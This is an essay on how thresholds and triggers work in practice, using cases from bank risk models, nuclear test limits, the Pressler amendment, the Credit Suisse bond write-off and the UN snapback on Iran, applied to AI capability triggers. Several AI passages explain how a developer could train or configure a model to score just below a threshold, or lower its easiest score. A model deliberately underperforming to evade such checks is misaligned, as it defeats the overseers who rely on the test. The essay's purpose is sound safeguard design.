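The penalty was also weak. A bank's capital requirement for trading risk was normally three times its ten-day VaR, rising to four times after ten breaches in a year. If losses followed a normal distribution, a bank that understated its VaR by a quarter would expect about ten breaches in 250 trading days. It would then have to hold 4 × 0.75 = 3 times its true VaR, the same as an honest bank, but until then it would hold a quarter less. The closer scrutiny was therefore the main deterrent.

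*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares 15 banks' estimates of the chance that the same borrowers would default. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The gap reached one percentage point, while the median estimate was 0.7%. A difference that large could raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to 33%, for example from 7% to 9.3%, without any new equity.

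The pattern persisted after Plosser and Santos adjusted for lasting differences between banks, which makes it less likely that weaker banks were just more optimistic. It was also strongest for loans to private companies, which outsiders find hardest to assess. The weaker banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks knew more than they reported. Neither study proves that any particular bank lied, because the rules gave banks wide discretion over their models.

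### A limit inside the margin of error

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from the seismic waves they produced.

Making an explosion ten times as large raises the magnitude of those waves by only about 0.75. A reading that is 0.3 too high therefore multiplies the estimated size by 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5, and makes a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of nearly 380. Such errors were a real concern because American scientists had worked out the relationship mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lay above colder rock, so an explosion of the same size produced a higher reading.

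From 1984 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit, while many seismologists thought the evidence was consistent with compliance. The treaty came into force only in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet test, with a new protocol that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site.

Random error would have caused disputes even without the difference in rock. Suppose that 95% of estimates are within a factor of two of the true size. A test of exactly 150 kilotons then appears to break the limit half the time, and a test of 100 kilotons does so about 13% of the time. A test of 250 kilotons appears legal about 7% of the time. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but they could still argue about which breaches were slight and unintended.

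### Remedies and what they cost

People cannot deliberately stop just below a threshold they don't know, but keeping it secret defeats much of the purpose of a tripwire. Staff and investors cannot prepare for a halt at an unknown level, and outsiders cannot check whether the people who know the threshold applied it. Publishing the threshold but keeping the test questions secret preserves more of the tripwire's benefit.

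A random threshold is a compromise. The government in the factory example could announce that it will draw the limit at random from between 90 and 110 tonnes. A factory at 99 tonnes has a 45% chance of needing filters, and each tonne it cuts lowers that chance by five percentage points, so no single tonne is worth much effort to hide. However, two factories with the same emissions may face different consequences, which is hard to defend when the consequence is severe.

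A sliding scale, such as a fee on every tonne, spreads the incentive in the same way without a lottery. It removes the reason to bunch just below a threshold, but people still have a reason to misreport. Capital requirements based on VaR rise steadily with reported risk, and the evidence suggests that banks under pressure still understated their risk. Some consequences, such as a halt in AI development, are also hard to divide into small steps.

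Using several measures makes it harder to redesign an AI system to stay below the threshold, but only if crossing the limit on any one measure is enough to fire the trigger. Suppose each of three measures misses 10% of crossings and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, and their errors are independent. If any one measure can fire the trigger, the trigger misses 0.1% of crossings but raises a false alarm in 27% of safe cases. If all three must agree, the trigger misses 27% of crossings and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe cases, and a developer can avoid it by lowering whichever score is easiest to lower.

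Extra measures also make a rule harder to follow. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), one commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that others might break it unknowingly or give up lawful sales to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified some of the calculations.

A rule can instead depend on a product's purpose. The 2023 chip rule treats a chip more strictly if its maker "designed or marketed" it for data centres. CSET expected officials and lawyers to judge this from the chip's features and advertising. Such a test covers designs that nobody foresaw, but companies cannot be sure in advance how officials will apply it. The January 2026 requirement that a chip already be on sale is much clearer, and no maker can satisfy it with a new design. However, it also excludes new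 chips that are less powerful than the ones it allows.

For AI, a purpose test works best as an addition to a numerical threshold. If a model scores just below the threshold and its developer trained or configured it to score low, an independent body could still apply the consequence. The body should not be able to excuse a model that has crossed the threshold.

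## Who declares that the threshold has been crossed

The chip rules and the nuclear test treaty both left room for argument about whether someone had crossed the threshold. A trigger therefore needs a declarer, a person or body whose finding settles the argument. In the 1980s the US government kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb while the evidence of a weapons programme grew. In March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator took only a weekend to find that Credit Suisse had met a trigger in its bonds, and a court later held that the bank had not met it.

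### Pakistan and the Pressler amendment

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States supported the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Pakistan was also building a plant to enrich uranium. US law already barred most aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology outside international safeguards, but waivers allowed aid to Pakistan from 1982.

In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others proposed a further condition requiring the administration to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its supporters in Congress won a weaker version, which Senator Larry Pressler backed. As Hathaway explained in *Confrontation and Retreat*, the Pressler amendment banned most economic and military aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that US aid would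 significantly reduce the risk of its possessing one.

This was a strict trigger on paper, because aid would stop if the president did nothing. But dropping the word "developing" moved the threshold from a weapons programme, which US intelligence had already detected, to a finished device. The condition about reducing risk was a forecast, so a president could assert it almost regardless of what Pakistan was doing.

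Declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* show that in July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler. Walters told Zia that US intelligence had caught Pakistani agents ordering parts for nuclear weapons abroad. Zia denied it. Walters reported that unless Zia was unaware of the orders, he was the "most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". That November, Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances". Given this evidence, Reagan could hardly have certified under Glenn's wording.

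The evidence grew stronger after the amendment passed. In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that Zia "has lied to us again". Zia had assured Washington that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, but Adelman reported that Pakistan was reaching enrichment levels high enough for "one or more nuclear devices". He wanted Reagan to make Zia choose between US aid and enrichment, but accepted that if Zia refused, the administration might have to "tough it out" with Congress to keep the aid going.

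In a briefing book the next month, the State Department estimated that the plant could supply several devices a year at full capacity, but judged that Pakistan did not possess one. Reagan issued the certification that autumn. In July 1987 US customs officers arrested a man who was trying to buy supplies for the plant, and a court convicted him later that year. Shultz had warned Reagan in 1982 about Zia's broken promises, but he recommended that Washington "now certify", according to the archive's record of Adelman's *Certification on Pakistan* (1987), and Reagan did so.

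These certifications may have been literally true, because a country that has the design and the uranium for a bomb but has not assembled one arguably does not "possess" one. The weaker wording let officials who completely distrusted Zia support a certificate that they could defend word for word.

It also gave them a reason not to learn more. The Wilson Center concluded that officials feared hearing the truth from Pakistan because it would have made certification impossible. Zia had promised not to "embarrass" the US government, and in practice embarrassment became the threshold, so secret progress did not force a decision the way a nuclear test or a public scandal would have. A president has much less discretion under a law such as the Glenn amendment, which ties sanctions to a nuclear explosion that other countries can detect.

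State Department officials wanted to continue aid because they believed that a country with modern conventional weapons and a reliable ally would feel less need for a bomb, and that cutting aid would end US influence. But Pakistan kept enriching uranium throughout, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Under the amendment, the president was also supposed to determine a fact, not decide whether the war mattered more.

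Congress also had doubts. In 1987 it let the waiver of the older enrichment law expire, which temporarily halted new aid commitments, and then renewed it for two and a half years instead of the six that Reagan wanted. Certification continued until October 1990, when President George H. W. Bush was unable to provide it and most aid ended. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, which made Pakistan less useful. The timing suggests that the withdrawal led to the end of certification, but does not prove it. Aid continued for 20 months after the withdrawal, and new evidence about the bomb may also have contributed, which the declassified papers cannot show because they end in 1987.

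### Credit Suisse's two triggers

Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds had one trigger based on a number and another based on a description. The numerical trigger depended on the bank's CET1 ratio. Swiss rules required a bank of its importance to write off such bonds by the time that ratio fell below 7%. Nobody disputes that Credit Suisse was still above its trigger in March 2023. Customers were withdrawing money because they had lost confidence in the bank, but as at Silicon Valley Bank, the capital ratio did not reflect this.

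The other trigger was a "viability event". The judgment that later reviewed the case, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Teilentscheid vom 1. Oktober 2025* (2025), quotes the contract's two versions of it:

- **Version A.** The regulator, FINMA, has notified the bank that ordinary measures to improve its capital are inadequate or unfeasible, and that a write-off is therefore essential to prevent it from failing. The write-off has to include the bank's other loss-absorbing instruments.
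- **Version B.** Ordinary measures to improve the bank's capital are inadequate or unfeasible, and the bank has received an irrevocable promise of extraordinary public support. The support improves its capital adequacy or is about to, and FINMA determines that the bank would have failed without it.

Version B explicitly gave FINMA the power to determine whether the bank would have failed, but not whether the support improved the bank's capital, which was the main issue in the dispute.

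The Swiss central bank lent Credit Suisse about CHF 68 billion on 16 and 17 March. On Sunday 19 March the government announced that UBS, its larger rival, would take it over. At 16:24 that day Credit Suisse emailed FINMA to argue that no viability event had occurred. It said the planned measures would preserve liquidity, "not capital", and a write-off would be a "gift" of about CHF 16 billion to UBS's shareholders. Two hours later FINMA replied that it would order the write-off if the bank did not act itself. At 20:00 the government amended an emergency ordinance to give FINMA that power, and FINMA's order arrived at 22:01 and took effect immediately.

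Holders of bonds with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion lost their entire investment. Credit Suisse's shareholders, who would normally take losses first, received compensation in the takeover.

### What the court decided

About 3,000 bondholders appealed in some 360 cases, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). On 1 October 2025 the court ruled in one of these cases and revoked FINMA's order.

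The court treated the bond terms as a private contract. Under Swiss law, a court first looks for what both sides actually meant. Credit Suisse's email showed that the bank, like the bondholders, read version B as covering only public support needed because the bank's capital was inadequate. The court found that the wording led to the same conclusion. It also thought this reading made practical sense, because writing off a bond turns debt into equity but brings in no cash, so it does not directly help a bank that is running out of it.

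On that reading, the facts were against FINMA. Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements, and FINMA itself had considered the bank solvent that weekend. The central bank's loans increased the bank's assets and debts equally, which left its equity unchanged. The government had also offered to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses, but it made that offer to UBS.

FINMA had not relied on version A in its order and first raised it in court. The court rejected it for similar reasons, and also because Credit Suisse had left outstanding a $2.5 billion note with the same trigger. FINMA replied that the note no longer counted towards the bank's regulatory capital.

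Without support in the contract, FINMA needed a clear legal power to take the bondholders' property. The court found the banking statute too vague to provide that power. It also found the Sunday evening amendment unconstitutional, partly because the amendment left FINMA to make a decision that the government should have made.

The court also said it would defer to the regulator, FINMA, on technical judgments about the bank's finances, but not on what the contract meant. FINMA and UBS had to prove that the viability event had occurred.

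### The case for FINMA

FINMA (2025) described the write-off as part of a package to stabilise Credit Suisse. It argued in court that the bank would not have survived the following Monday without state help. The bank's subsidiaries would have had to value their assets at quick-sale prices, and the losses would have consumed much of the group's capital. The loans prevented this, so in FINMA's view they did improve the bank's capital. FINMA also argued that bondholders would have lost everything under any alternative, and that they had accepted this risk in return for high interest.

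The court answered that FINMA had already prepared a restructuring order and a bankruptcy order, so a sudden collapse was not the only alternative to the loans. In a restructuring, the law allows the regulator to reduce creditors' claims only after shareholders have lost their whole stake, and the bondholders could have appealed. The court therefore could not be certain that the bondholders would have lost everything.

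CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a commentary from a Swiss banking law centre, criticised the ruling as formalistic. It argued that a crisis of confidence would sooner or later have destroyed Credit Suisse's capital. The bank met the legal minimum but no longer had enough capital to reassure its customers. The write-off and the guarantee together gave UBS a cushion of about CHF 25 billion, and without the write-off the merger might have failed or the state might have had to guarantee more. The bonds were trading at around 30% of face value before the weekend, so investors had seen the danger.

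This explains well why FINMA wanted the write-off, but it is a weaker argument that the contract allowed it. A low price shows that investors feared heavy losses, but a bankruptcy could also have caused those losses. CDBF itself thought the real surprise was the payment to shareholders.

FINMA could also have avoided the problem years earlier. Swiss rules required such bonds to absorb losses before a bank used public support, whether or not that support improved its capital. But FINMA approved Credit Suisse's narrower clause before the bank sold the bonds, as finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* pointed out.

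FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling's effect, so the bonds remain worthless for now, according to Lindemann Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. The lower court has suspended the other cases until the appeal is decided. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) discussed what a related decision might mean for it. In that decision, the Supreme Court had just upheld the cancellation of bonuses for Credit Suisse managers and criticised the same lower court for reading the law too narrowly. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) reported a further decision that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue.

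These decisions support FINMA's argument about its legal powers more than its argument about the contract. If the Supreme Court finds the emergency ordinance sufficient, it could uphold the write-off even if no viability event occurred, and the bond's trigger would then have protected investors only until the government changed the law.

### Opposite errors

Reagan certified that Pakistan had not crossed a threshold while his officials worked to avoid evidence that it had. FINMA declared that a threshold had been crossed when, if the lower court was right, the terms had not been met. Both were managing a crisis, and each finding matched what the declarer's plan required. Reagan needed aid to continue, and FINMA needed the merger to succeed. Neither had to lie, because phrases such as "possess" and "improving capital adequacy" were vague enough to allow the convenient reading.

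Some of these errors are easier to correct than others. Money can make up for a wrongful write-off, but no court could have reversed Pakistan's progress towards a bomb. Bondholders had property rights and could go to court, although the first ruling took two and a half years. The remedy is still uncertain, since CDBF doubted that the bonds could be revived. Damages based on the price before the weekend would be about CHF 5 billion, and a bond investor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) asked who would pay.

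AI triggers have the same asymmetry. A developer can resume a halted project and receive compensation for the delay, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. The consequence should therefore take effect as soon as the declarer makes a finding, with any appeal afterwards, as with FINMA's order.

### Choosing the declarer

How much evidence a declarer demands depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose that a declarer considers only its own interests, bears h of the harm from an unaddressed crossing and loses c if the consequence follows. It will find a crossing only if the chance of one, q, satisfies

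q > c ÷ h

With the figures from the earlier worked example, someone who counted everyone's losses would act when q was above 30 ÷ 100, or 30%. The developer would require q to be above 30 ÷ 20, or 150%, so no evidence would be enough. A commercial partner that gains from the consequence has a negative c, so it would declare a crossing even without evidence.

A panel or court has no direct stake, but its members may care about their reputation or reappointment. If a false alarm costs them a and a missed crossing costs them b, they will find a crossing when

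q > a ÷ (a + b)

The people who decide whether the threshold has been crossed should declare a crossing once its probability reaches 30%. They would apply that standard if a missed crossing hurt them about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. But if the developer chose and paid them, a false alarm might hurt them four times as much as a miss. They would then require a probability of 80%, and would dismiss the positive test in the example, which left a 69% chance of a real crossing.

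| Declarer | What it knows | What it gains from a finding | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound party, such as an AI developer | The most, including unpublished tests | Usually nothing, and it bears the consequence | Missed crossings |
| Counterparty, such as a commercial partner | What the contract lets it see | New rights or money, if the terms favour it | False alarms |
| Regulator managing a crisis | Confidential information from the firms it supervises | A tool for its own plan | Whichever error suits the plan |
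| Expert panel | What the parties disclose, plus its own expertise | Little directly, but members may want reappointment | Depends on who appoints and pays it |
| Court | The evidence that each side presents | Nothing | A correct finding that comes too late |
| Formula | Only the numbers that someone enters | Nothing | Both, if the measure is poor |

The US administration was the bound party under the Pressler amendment, because the law restricted its spending. The Credit Suisse case shows how closely a party's reading of a trigger can match its interests. In March 2023 the bank told FINMA that there had been no viability event and warned that a write-off would make it hard to sell such bonds again. UBS then took over the bank, along with its place in the lawsuit and the benefit of the CHF 16.5 billion write-off, and argued that the viability event had occurred under the same contract.

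A formula removes this kind of argument, but someone still has to supply its inputs. It also misses any danger it doesn't measure, which is why bank regulators wanted a viability event in addition to the CET1 trigger. A court is the most neutral option, but it is too slow to make the first finding on an AI model that is weeks from release. A panel is faster, and OpenAI and Microsoft chose one in 2025 to verify any claim that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence.

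No single party has both the best information and the right incentives to declare that the threshold has been crossed, so a contract or law should divide the work. The developer should have to disclose its tests, and a panel that it neither appoints nor pays should decide whether the threshold has been crossed. A formula can serve as a backstop that the panel cannot overrule, and a court can review the panel's decision afterwards. The panel should publish its reasons when it decides, which would make it harder to defend the decision on different grounds later, as FINMA tried to do with version A.

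The terms should also state how much evidence the panel needs. A trigger that applies when "the model has the capability" requires near certainty, while one that applies when "the panel cannot rule out the capability" makes uncertainty a reason to act. OpenAI applied the second, weaker test to Astra in August 2026.

Finally, whoever makes the finding should not also decide whether the consequence is worthwhile. If Congress had left the finding on Pakistan's bomb to an independent body, Reagan could still have asked Congress to let the aid continue. But he would have had to argue openly that the Afghan war mattered more than the bomb, instead of certifying that there was no bomb.

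## Waivers, amendments and sanctions that return by default

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Nobody disputed that the tests met the threshold for sanctions in US law, and President Clinton imposed them within days. Two months later Congress began to undo the sanctions, largely because American farmers and companies were paying part of the cost. UN sanctions on Iran had more powerful opponents. Russia and China, which can each veto a Security Council resolution, tried to stop those sanctions from returning in 2025 and failed. The main difference was who had to agree under each rule before the sanctions could be cancelled.

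### A law without an exit

Senator John Glenn's amendment dates from 1977, but Congress rewrote it in 1994. Grimmett (2001), in *Nuclear Sanctions*, set out its terms. The threshold was an event: a country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 received or detonated one. Once the president determined that this had happened, he had to take several steps "forthwith":

- End foreign aid, except humanitarian aid and food.
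- End arms sales, arms export licences and military financing.
- Refuse government credit and loan guarantees.
- Oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
- Bar American banks from lending to the country's government, except for food purchases.
- Restrict exports of certain goods and technology.

The president could not waive any of these sanctions on his own. He could delay them for up to 30 days of a congressional session by certifying that immediate sanctions would harm national security. If he did, the Senate could then use a fast procedure to consider a resolution that would let him waive them. But the law had no provision for ending the sanctions once they began, whatever the country did afterwards. Another section of the same 1994 act, on people who finance nuclear proliferation, does have one. It keeps its sanctions in place for 12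 months and then lets the president end them if he makes certain findings.

India tested on 11 and 13 May, and Clinton imposed sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and he sanctioned it on 30 May. He did not use the delay in either case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, US officials told India's government after the first tests that it could avoid sanctions by renouncing further tests and the deployment of nuclear weapons. India's second round of tests ended that offer.

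### Congress changes its mind

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | Congress exempts Agriculture Department credit for food exports until 30 September 1999, and medicine and fertiliser permanently |
| 21 October 1998 | Congress lets the president waive most of the economic sanctions for up to a year |
| 1 December 1998 | Clinton waives many of them |
| 25 October 1999 | Congress lets the president waive all the sanctions with no time limit |
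| 27 October 1999 | Clinton waives a long list of restrictions on India and a shorter one on Pakistan |
| 22 September 2001 | President George W. Bush waives the rest, 11 days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington |

The first exemption fixed a gap in the 1994 law, which exempted food from its bans on aid and bank loans but not from its ban on government credit. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, and it used US export guarantees to pay for almost all its American wheat. It was about to hold an auction for 365,000 tonnes, closing on 15 July. The Senate skipped its usual committee review and voted 98–0 for the exemption, which became law on 14 July. American farmers won the contract. Hathaway found that hardly anyone mentioned nuclear proliferation in the House debate.

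The Senate's wheat bill originally let the president waive other sanctions too, but Glenn got that provision dropped by threatening to filibuster, or delay the vote with speeches. Within days, while Glenn was away training for a space shuttle flight, the Senate approved a similar waiver in another bill. A congressional insider later told Hathaway that nobody had planned the timing, but that it was more than a happy coincidence.

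Besides farmers, American companies wanted relief because they hoped to sell to India's growing middle class, and groups such as the U.S.-India Business Council lobbied for the waivers. The Indian-American population had more than tripled since 1980, to 1.2 million, and by mid-1999 the House caucus on India had 115 members. Some members of Congress also saw India as a counterweight to China. The Clinton administration wanted waiver powers for its negotiations, and it had long disliked the older sanctions on Pakistan under the Pressler amendment. The 1999 law let the president waive those as well, so 17 months after its tests Pakistan was in a better position under American non-proliferation law than at any time since 1990.

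Few people had an equally direct interest in keeping the sanctions, whose main remaining benefit was to warn other countries against testing a weapon. No member of Congress represented the people whom that warning protected.

The administration had also softened the sanctions before it had any power to waive them. The State Department repeatedly promised an order to stop American banks from lending to the Indian and Pakistani governments, but nobody ever issued it. For six months the banks decided for themselves what the law required. In July 1998 officials gave a "green light" to IMF negotiations on a loan to Pakistan, although the law required the United States to oppose the loan in a vote. India lost only about $12 million of a planned $54 million in direct aid in 1998, because most of the aid was exempt. The larger costs came from suspended export credit and postponed World Bank loans.

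### Did rigid sanctions hinder diplomacy?

In September 1998, Stuart Eizenstat, a senior State Department official, argued to senators that presidential waivers had made other sanctions laws more effective, while the automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan had worked against American diplomatic and commercial interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions*. Even Glenn agreed that his amendment was obsolete.

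The strongest point in Eizenstat's favour is that nothing India or Pakistan did could end the sanctions, so American diplomats could not offer to lift them in return for a concession. Clinton could make that offer once he had waiver powers. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Waives Many Test-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*, the administration said when it announced the first waivers that both countries had stopped testing, promised to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and to tighten export controls, and agreed to support talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons.

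These gains were modest. Neither country accepted limits on its missiles or an immediate halt to producing nuclear material, and neither signed the test ban treaty by their own deadline of September 1999. Congress still passed the bill granting the unlimited waiver on 13 and 14 October 1999, just after Pakistan's army had overthrown the elected government. Only one member of Congress spoke up to question relief for Pakistan at that moment.

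Eizenstat's argument also concerns only what happens after a test. The law was meant to prevent one, and a sanction that the president can lift deters less than one he cannot. The rigid threat may still have been useful, even though India and Pakistan both tested despite a law that left him no choice. Hathaway pointed out that American pressure may have slowed both programmes for years. Once the two countries had tested, the threat had failed to stop them, and carrying it out would mostly do harm. The flood plain case has the same problem, because the promise was worth making but keeping it looked foolish once the houses were there.

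A better law would have stated in advance what a sanctioned country had to do to get relief. The 1999 act took a small step in that direction by making a waiver lapse if the country tested again, but it left everything else to the president.

### A vote that works in reverse

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran expected someone to try to block sanctions. The Security Council can normally impose sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes them. Under that rule, if the Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran and Iran had then broken the agreement, Russia or China could have vetoed their return.

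Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the question. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The snapback procedure has five steps:

1. A state that participates in the agreement notifies the Council of something that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". This starts a 30-day clock.
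2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the proposal within the 30 days.
4. If it adopts the resolution, relief continues.
5. If it does not, the six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

| What happens | Ordinary vote to impose sanctions | Snapback vote to continue relief |
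|---|---|---|
| Nine or more members in favour, no veto | Sanctions begin | Relief continues |
| A permanent member vetoes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine members in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| The Council does nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

A veto in the snapback vote protects the trigger because it lets the sanctions return. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could restore them alone, and any seven Security Council members could do so together by withholding their votes. A complaining state could start the countdown on its own judgment, without confirmation from an inspector or court.

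The complainant could also stop the sanctions from returning by informing the Council before the deadline that Iran had resolved the problem. This gave the easiest way out to the state that had complained, where it does the least damage. A reversed default can protect permissions as well as sanctions. Under the same resolution, a joint commission's recommendation on whether to allow a nuclear-related sale to Iran took effect unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days.

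### The 2025 snapback

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from an independent research group, gives their grounds. Iran had more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, including several hundred kilograms enriched to 60%. It was running thousands of advanced centrifuges to enrich uranium and had cut back monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. The three governments had offered to extend Resolution 2231 temporarily if Iran let the inspectors back in, accounted for its most enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

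South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September. When the Council voted on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continued relief, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. On 25 September Russia and China asked for a vote on their own draft, introduced in August, which would have extended the agreement and the resolution by six months. The Council rejected it on 26 September by the same count, with 4 in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, which was the evening of the 27th in New York.

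Continued relief fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it. But reversing the question still decided the outcome. If the Council had voted on new sanctions in the ordinary way and the same nine members had supported them, the resolution would have had the nine votes it needed, but Russia or China would have vetoed it.

A default in favour of the consequence is not enough by itself. The Glenn sanctions also continued unless somebody voted to end them, but Congress and the president could lift them with a majority vote and a signature, and both wanted to. Glenn could obstruct a bill only while he was in Washington. In the Security Council, by contrast, three governments that wanted to keep the threat had permanent vetoes.

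### What the reversed vote could not settle

Snapback was meant to be impossible to block, but someone still had to decide who could file the complaint that triggered it. In August 2020 the first Trump administration tried to trigger snapback to stop a UN arms embargo on Iran from expiring. Most other Council members rejected the attempt because the United States had left the agreement in May 2018 and was no longer a participant. Kelsey Davenport, an arms control specialist interviewed in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, said that the Council's president had refused to proceed for that reason. The attempt could be stopped because the resolution lists the United States by name among the participants but does not say in its main text what happens when one leaves.

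The trigger was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 would end and the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. European governments therefore had to use snapback before then or lose it. They also wanted to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council presidency. Davenport thought that without snapback the Council was unlikely to put new pressure on Iran unless Iran clearly moved to build a weapon.

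The deadline came at a poor time for diplomacy, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June and Iran had suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In September Iran reached a new arrangement with the IAEA, but it set no dates for access, so nobody could have tested it before the deadline. An expiry date makes a severe trigger easier to agree to, and Iran wanted this one because it wanted the Council to treat it as a normal country. But an expiry date also gives whoever holds the threat a reason to carry it out on the last possible day, even if waiting would be wiser.

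Russia and China responded by denying that the trigger had fired. In Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, the Russian ambassador argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and skipped the agreement's procedure for settling disputes. His British counterpart replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant. Her reading is closer to the text, which makes the participant's belief the only test. But the agreement itself provided for a dispute procedure of up to 35 days before a complaint to the Council, and the Europeans had started one in January 2020 and then suspended it.

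Russia and China maintain that all the UN sanctions on Iran ended permanently on 18 October 2025, but UN staff treat them as back in force. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the staff have reinstated the sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees it.

### Iran's response and the loss of inspections

The returning sanctions also put inspections at risk. Resolution 2231 records Iran's warning that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop keeping its side of the agreement. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reported that Iran would suspend its September arrangement with the inspectors after the sanctions returned, although its president said it would stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

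A year later the inspectors could not verify the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium, according to the British ambassador's statement in *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). In September 2026 the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

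Iran gave up a new inspection arrangement in direct response to the snapback sanctions, though other events also contributed to the outcome. Inspectors had already lost access to the bombed sites after the attacks of June 2025, and a wider war between Iran, Israel and the United States began in February 2026. An AI developer facing a halt might similarly shut out the testers who found that its model had crossed the threshold. This is a reason to make testers' access a separate obligation that continues after the trigger takes effect.

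### Enforcement after the sanctions returned

Restoring the sanctions required no agreement in the Council, but enforcing them did. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, and the Council also appoints the committee's chair and its panel of expert monitors by consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes what followed:

- The committee had no chair, because the dispute prevented the Council from agreeing on chairs for any of its subsidiary bodies in 2026.
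- In April, China and Russia reportedly rejected the candidates for the expert panel and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list.
- In March, they blocked the Council's monthly programme because it included a briefing on the committee's work. The United States held the briefing anyway, after winning a procedural vote by 11 to 2. Vetoes do not apply to such votes.

Whether each of the two monitoring bodies survived depended on its own default. The committee has no fixed term, so it continues to exist on paper. The panel has a fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed its renewal, although 11 Council members voted in favour. By then, the Council had already gone a year without agreeing on anyone to serve on the panel (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring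 of UN sanctions on Iran*). The United States is now seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

The drafters could have reduced this problem by extending the reversed default to enforcement. The resolution could have kept the previous chair in office, or let the Secretary-General's nominees to the panel take up their posts unless the Council rejected them. The need was less obvious in 2015, because Russia did not veto a similar panel on North Korea until 2024.

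The effect of the weak enforcement is also hard to measure. Davenport expected the restored UN sanctions to have little economic effect, because American sanctions had already ended most trade with Iran after 2018. Their main force was legal, as they again prohibit Iran from enriching uranium and other countries from supplying its nuclear and missile programmes. The United Kingdom insists that they bind every UN member, but Russia and China do not accept this, and the Council has little power to make them comply.

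### How often lenders renegotiate

Private lenders use and change triggers far more often than governments do. A bank loan to a company usually contains covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below four times annual earnings. A breach normally lets the lender demand early repayment.

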